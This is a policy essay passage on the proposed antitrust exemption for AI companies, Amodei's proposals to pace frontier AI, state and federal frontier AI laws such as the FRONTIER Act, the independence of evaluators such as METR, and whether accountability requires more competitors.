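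Informal approval from the White House would not be a reliable defence either. The Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that officials' knowledge or encouragement does not excuse an illegal agreement without authority from Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed at the end of September, was voluntary. Amodei wrote in his second essay that it advocated steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. That kind of promise needs an antitrust exemption much less than a limit on the pace of development does.

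The press reported the suit in September, days after it was filed, and the four companies did not immediately comment. Defendants in such a suit usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss it. The judge would then assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide whether they plausibly describe an agreement. The judge would not decide at that stage whether slowing AI is a good idea or whether the companies had slowed down.

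### The carve-out in the defence bill

Some senators were working on an exemption before Amodei asked for one. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, so support for an exemption also crossed party lines.

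An act of Congress could protect companies from suits like *Buist*, which an agency cannot do. The defence bill is an attractive place to put this protection because Congress passes one almost every year, and a short provision can become law without a separate vote. Anti-monopoly campaigners have a reason to object to this route, because a change to the Sherman Act would normally get hearings, whereas legislators can add or remove a paragraph of a very long bill in private negotiations.

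The word "narrow" leaves the most important choices open. An exemption for warnings about dangerous model behaviour would fill a gap left by the existing exemption for cybersecurity threats. An exemption for joint limits on training or release would be a much larger concession. The effect of any exemption would also depend on whether it blocked state and private suits, whether officials had to supervise the talks, and when it expired.

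Gold's report says the senators secured the exemption before later negotiations, so its place in the final bill was uncertain by September. The bill still had not passed in mid-November, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged legislators to leave out additions that he thought would harm the American chip industry. His complaint was about chips, not the antitrust exemption, but a demand to remove extra provisions puts any added provision at risk. If the exemption were left out of the final text, it would need another bill.

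### From a waiver to a law

On 30 November Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which outlined a federal law based on five principles, none of them an antitrust waiver. Developers would assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself without people, and would set a pace for frontier progress more generally.

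He had also changed his summary of the September plan, from companies coordinating with one another, with government support where the law required it, to democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. A binding law would avoid much of the antitrust problem. Unlike a waiver, it would also slow developers that never wanted to join the talks.

According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the law would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the training or release, subject to a defined administrative process. Like a licensing requirement, this power could keep a developer out of the market,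 so the effect on competition depends on which developers the law covers.

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, attacked the proposal on that point, writing that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious." OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists were asking Congress for a threshold of 10^25 training operations. The article puts leading models such as Claude and Gemini at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. Sacks said the lower number would cover as many small models and companies as possible. He also thought that a start-up that trained an open model of that size a little further would presumably inherit all the duties.

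His objection is about the fixed costs of compliance. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for California's thresholds, with chips at $2 an hour and a hypothetical $10 million compliance bill.

| Training operations | Approximate cost of the run | Compliance as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 72% |
| 10^26 | $139 million | 7% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 0.7% |

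If Sacks described the lobbying accurately, he has a good argument against that threshold. It would be ten times lower than the one in California's SB 53 and impose a heavy burden on a developer that could barely afford the training run. The burden could be even heavier for a company that spent $100,000 adapting someone else's open model. But 10^25 has a precedent in the European Union's AI Act, which uses it to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

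Congress could also meet most of his objection while keeping the law, by raising the threshold, adding a revenue test like California's, or exempting small modifications, as SB 1047 did for those costing no more than $10 million. The accusation that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups would be much less convincing if the company accepted such changes, and somewhat more convincing if it insisted on a low threshold with no exemptions.

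The details of the proposed law are better evidence of Anthropic's motives than the timing of the essays. In September Karpf noted that the company was ahead. By the time of the second essay, OhmyNews was citing evaluations in which Gemini 4 outperformed Claude and ChatGPT, and suggesting that Anthropic wanted a slowdown because Google was catching up. Critics can find a selfish motive in either position, because a leader can gain from protecting its lead and a company that is losing its lead can gain from more time.

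Hot Air makes a different accusation, that the outside organisations likely to inspect AI companies have too many personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Raising the compute threshold would not answer that objection, because a large rival could still face an inspector it had reason to distrust.

### Where safety advocates stood

The waiver was a company's request, and the dispute over it mainly involved companies, officials and competition lawyers. Some people who work on AI safety had already supported exemptions. Felstead, for example, had proposed one for exchanging information about risks and another for temporary pauses, and the Law Reform Institute had drafted a similar bill. Both wanted Congress to grant the exemptions, with conditions, so they did not necessarily support whatever waiver Amodei had in mind. The employees who signed the July letter wanted developers to slow down,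 but that does not mean they wanted companies to settle the pace among themselves.

Hanley and Rao opposed the waiver, though they fit better on the anti-monopoly side of the dispute. The best-known campaign groups, including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, had no well-known position on it by early December. Their Pro-Human AI Declaration came out six months before Amodei's request, so it does not settle where they stand. But its principle against undue corporate influence over the rules would be hard to reconcile with private talks in which the companies set a common pace without the government.

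Safety advocates could also criticise Amodei for asking too little. In response to the second essay, TheZvi noted that the five principles were meant as a minimum and that Amodei opposed a broad federal override of state laws, but still considered even the best of Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". Bernie Sanders had gone further before the first essay appeared, with a plan to ban superintelligence. On 15 September he and Steve Bannon warned an audience in Washington that AI companies were putting human interests at risk. A legal ban would not require an antitrust waiver, and Sanders can support a ban without trusting Anthropic.

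Amodei's request therefore does not prove that safety campaigners are inconsistent about monopoly. To prove that, critics would need to find a campaigner who denounces the companies' power and also wants those companies to set a joint limit without public control. But the campaigners' silence leaves their position incomplete. A group that wants developers to slow down while Congress debates a law has to decide whether it would accept an agreement between those developers, and who should supervise it.

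## Accountability in place of market structure, 2023 to 2026

Safety campaigners who attack Big Tech mostly ask for binding duties rather than more companies. Their best defence is that they object to power nobody can check, and that the number of companies is a separate matter. When Governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier AI law for Illinois in July 2026, he said the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law imposes duties on those companies but does not try to increase their number.

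The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dominant developer is objectionable because it can do great harm without answering to anyone who could stop it or make it pay.
2. Binding duties, with somebody able to enforce them, make a developer answer for what it does.
3. Such duties work as well on two developers as on twenty.
4. So a person can oppose the power of dominant developers without wanting more of them.

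The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise fits a campaigner who worries about catastrophes or political power, but not one who complains about high prices or lost innovation. The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because the number of developers may affect whether anyone can enforce duties on them.

### The utility model

American law has treated some dominant firms this way for about 150 years. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the price of storing grain in Chicago, where nine firms controlled the fourteen large warehouses and agreed on their prices each year. The Court reasoned that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control, and it did not require Illinois to bring in more competitors.

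States later applied the same idea to electricity, water and telephones, using utility law to restrain monopolies without ending them. A public utility must usually serve everybody in its area, treat similar customers alike and charge only prices a commission approves. Traditionally, the commission lets the company recover its running costs plus a fair return on its capital. A company with $2 billion in yearly costs, $10 billion in capital and an allowed return of 8 per cent may collect $2.8 billion a year. In exchange, the utility often gets protection from newcomers, who need the commission's permission to build.

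The pricing rule would work poorly for frontier AI. Another $10 billion of data centres would raise the company's permitted yearly profit by $800 million, so the rule would reward a developer for adding computing power as fast as the commission allowed. The other duties would work better.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2023, Narechania and Sitaraman borrow from utility law but add other tools. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and think its basic structure is stable enough to regulate now. They prefer rules set in advance to antitrust cases, which take years and deal with one company's conduct after the event. The table lists most of their tools. The examples and likely effects in it are illustrations, not their own predictions.

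| Tool | Example | Whose power it limits | Number of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | A cloud company may not own an AI developer | Companies active in several layers | Unchanged, though the developer gets a new owner |
| Non-discrimination, for models | A developer must sell access on equal terms to businesses that compete with its own products | Developers | Unchanged |
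| Non-discrimination, for cloud | A cloud company must rent to all developers on equal terms | Cloud companies | May rise |
| Rate regulation | A commission caps the price of access to a model | Developers | Unchanged, or lower if the cap deters newcomers |
| Interoperability | Customers can move their data and tools to another model | Developers | May rise a little |
| Public option | The government rents out its own computing power, or trains its own model | Cloud companies or developers | May rise, or rises by one |
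| Entry restrictions and licences | A developer needs a permit | Depends on the conditions | May fall |

Separation, equal access to models and price caps could all limit power without adding a frontier developer. The list also includes restrictions on entry, so even writers who call their approach antimonopoly don't think more entry is always better. But none of the first six tools would directly prevent a catastrophe, because a developer could treat every customer fairly and still sell them a dangerous model.

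### What the laws and bills require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and, as written, cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so leaving them to avoid the laws would be expensive. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, as Tam notes.

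| Law or bill | Who has the main duties | Outside check | Can officials stop a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | None required | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers above 10^26 operations | One audit, on WTOP News' account | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
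| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Audit every year | No | Some duties start in January 2027, audits in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Above 10^26 operations, and over three years at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue | Audit every year | Yes, if catastrophic risk is imminent | In a House committee, with a rewrite under way |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Above 10^26 operations, and over three years at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue | The same audit, plus a licensed verifier | Yes, if catastrophic risk is imminent | In a House committee, with a rewrite under way |
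| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | Tests by the Energy Department | Yes, if the developer does not take part | Not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers at or above 10^25 operations | Review by a new AI department | Yes, approval needed before deployment | In committee in both chambers |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the federal bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without him. The new version would add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems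 help to build their successors with little human involvement.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their superintelligence ban in late September, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but bills not passed by then expire and must be reintroduced. President Trump could also veto any that pass. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a smaller bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would only require developers to maintain ways of shutting their systems down.

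### How each duty works

The lightest of the main duties is to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In Illinois, the framework must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. But developers choose their own promises and can revise them, so they can limit their accountability by promising little. The FRONTIER Act would let a new official in the Commerce Department set minimum requirements.

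An audit checks whether the developer kept those promises. During the debate in Illinois, the industry group TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly avoids this problem by separating two jobs. An auditor reports whether a large developer followed its framework, which is mostly a question of fact. For the very largest developers, a licensed verifier also judges whether the precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. People will disagree much more about the second judgement, but an auditor who cannot consider that question might have to approve a company that faithfully follows a bad plan.

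The government learns from incident reports about failures that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents, while Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has happened. Under a 72-hour rule, officials could have known about Google's intrusions of May 2026 months before the company disclosed them, if Google had noticed them and they met the legal definition. A report comes too late to prevent the incident, but it can warn other developers about the same fault.

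Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, including harm to people who never bought its product. It works poorly for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $100 million, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. A developer worth $500 billion would expect to pay $5 billion, so it has a much stronger reason to be careful. Liability may therefore restrain a rich monopolist more than a poor start-up. Compulsory insurance would reduce the difference, but a start-up might not be able to afford it.

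Embedded evaluators can see problems before a model reaches the public. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, company computers, office space and access close to that of its own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified. No law requires this arrangement, so it depends on Anthropic's consent.

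### Whether the number of firms affects enforcement

The best-known objection to binding duties is regulatory capture, which concentration can make easier. Suppose weaker enforcement would save the industry $100 million a year. Each of two equal developers would gain $50 million and have a strong reason to pay for lobbying, while each of twenty would gain $5 million and might leave the lobbying to the others. This counts against the third premise, but a regulator with two developers to supervise can put more staff on each, as Altman argued to the Senate in 2023.

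Several enforcers are harder to capture than one, however many firms there are. The FRONTIER Act would let both state attorneys general and the federal government sue, and would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. But the July version would also override state rules on catastrophic risk, so a developer that captured the Commerce Department could weaken the standard for the whole country. Trahan's rewrite is better on this point because it would leave stricter state laws in place.

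Fixed duties also cost small firms a larger share of their budgets, as the earlier example of a $10 million compliance bill showed. The size thresholds in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act remove much of this problem. A developer that just reaches the FRONTIER Act's large tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so three $10 million bills would equal 3 per cent of its spending. A start-up below that tier that trained one model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but would not need an audit.

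Revenue thresholds leave a different gap, because a laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell would escape the heavier duties in California and Illinois, and probably under the FRONTIER Act, even if it had the most dangerous model in the country. This exemption makes sense for protecting small businesses but not for holding powerful developers accountable. The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them, so it could not respond on its own if dangerous models became cheap to train.

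### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on the company it judges gives the public little protection. After Amodei recommended METR in September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that some of METR's money could be traced to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. If so, a favourable METR report could raise the value of a donor's investment. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz has said the shares bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker in the alleged funding chain, denied that the shares went to his organisation.

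METR states on its website that it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It lists foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences among its funders, along with the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It also uses "significant free tokens", meaning developers let it run their models without charge. If this account is accurate, Anthropic does not pay METR. But METR's stated rule covers companies and their employees, not outside shareholders, so it does not rebut Bass's claim.

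METR's founder, Beth Barnes, admitted in an undated forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The post describes a looser rule, under which METR would accept donations from some employees of AI companies if those donations made up less than half of its funding. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported the stricter rule in September, so the stricter rule is probably the current one.

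Hiring may be a bigger problem for METR than money. It announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, but Barnes said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Qualified researchers can earn far more at the companies they would be evaluating, where several of METR's staff used to work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomed the arrangement but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

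Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a republished CNBC report. Whoever is right, employees may become more cautious about what they tell evaluators, which makes a legal right of access more valuable than a company's invitation.

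The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and verifiers that right. Auditors could have no financial interest in the developer, nor the developer in them, and their pay could not depend on the result. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the developer would still choose its own verifier, as New York drivers choose the garage that tests their emissions, so verifiers could be tempted to be lenient to win business. The government could remove that temptation by assigning verifiers.

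The number of developers affects evaluators too. If there were only two and one shut METR out, METR would lose access to half the developers it exists to study, whereas with twenty it could more easily risk offending one. The number is unimportant only if evaluators have a legal right of access, so the third premise is much more secure for legal duties than for voluntary arrangements like Anthropic's.

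### Duties and the race

Accountability does not necessarily slow AI development. A developer can publish a framework, pass its audit and report its incidents while training models as fast as before. A duty that does slow a developer down puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals don't have the same duty. Oversight inside one company does not bind the others, so METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, cannot delay a model at Google.

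The state laws are stronger than voluntary arrangements here because they cover foreign developers that serve users in those states. They do little about a Chinese developer that sells only in China, and they would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that published its weights. They also don't give anyone the power to stop an AI model. In Gan's model of the race, a common rule greatly reduced the danger only when it could impose long delays on every developer.

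The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a power to stop one developer at a time. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for 90 days on a full one. Those 135 days are longer than one frontier developer's usual lead over the next, so an order could end a company's lead while its rivals carried on. The threat of an order might make all developers more careful, but setting a common pace would require the law to apply the same limit to every developer at once.

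### The case for changing the structure first

Many anti-monopoly writers would reject the second premise, because they think a company can become too powerful for any regulator to control. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that waiting gives AI companies time to entrench their economic and political power, which makes weak or no regulation more likely. They also attribute some harmful conduct to market structure. If they are right, a legislature that leaves the dominant companies intact may be able to pass only the duties those companies accept.

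The penalties in the FRONTIER Act illustrate the difficulty. A developer that broke one of the Act's reporting rules for a year could owe up to $365 million, which is less than 2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Defying an emergency order could cost the same company up to $3.65 billion a year, or about 18 per cent of revenue, and wilful defiance would be a crime. But a government that used the company's models for defence might hesitate to issue the order.

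Banks are a cautionary example. American examiners worked inside the largest ones before the 2008 crash but did not prevent it, and in 2013 the attorney general told the Senate that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. Utilities are a more mixed example. State commissions have restrained the prices of local monopolies for a century, but in 2021 the Ohio utility FirstEnergy admitted to bribing officials who could help it.

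Defenders of accountability can reply that a government too weak to enforce an audit is also too weak to break up the company. The anti-monopoly side reasonably answers that a break-up has to succeed only once, not every year under every president as supervision does. But a break-up can take years to win in court, and splitting a reckless developer in two would leave both companies reckless.

The two sides could agree on separating ownership of different layers of the AI industry. Making Google sell its cloud business, for example, would reduce its political and economic power without adding a frontier developer, and the government could also impose safety duties on Google's AI laboratory. The two sides would still disagree about whether those duties could wait until after the sale.

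### One audit judged by two standards

A law that required an audit and let the government block a release would test both views. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes such a law, modelled on aircraft certification and similar to the one he outlined in November. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The power to block a model would come with safeguards against political favouritism. The law could apply, for example, to models above 10^26 operations.

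In terms of competition, the law burdens newcomers in the same way as a licence. Suppose a start-up has spent about $139 million on its first training run, at the prices used earlier. If the test takes three months and staff cost $5 million a month, waiting adds $15 million, or about 11 per cent of the cost of training. A refusal could bankrupt the start-up, whereas an established company would lose one product. A deadline for the decision would help the start-up a good deal, and an exemption for smaller developers would help it more.

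For accountability, the power to block is the most valuable part, because without it a leading company could receive a damning report and release the model anyway. But if the law blocked only release, the company could still use the model for its own research. That would give it an advantage nobody else could buy, so a safety rule would have increased its power. The law would need to cover internal use as well, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do. It would also need to provide a fair hearing and an independent court, because an official who can block a model for any reason is not accountable either.

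An exemption for smaller developers satisfies both standards only until those developers can build dangerous models too, and then the standards conflict. Suppose there are five frontier developers, the audit drives out the smallest, and the other four submit to it. Someone who wants more competitors would count that as a loss, but someone who wants accountability could accept it if there were evidence that the remaining four answer to somebody, such as a profitable model that the government blocked and that stayed blocked.
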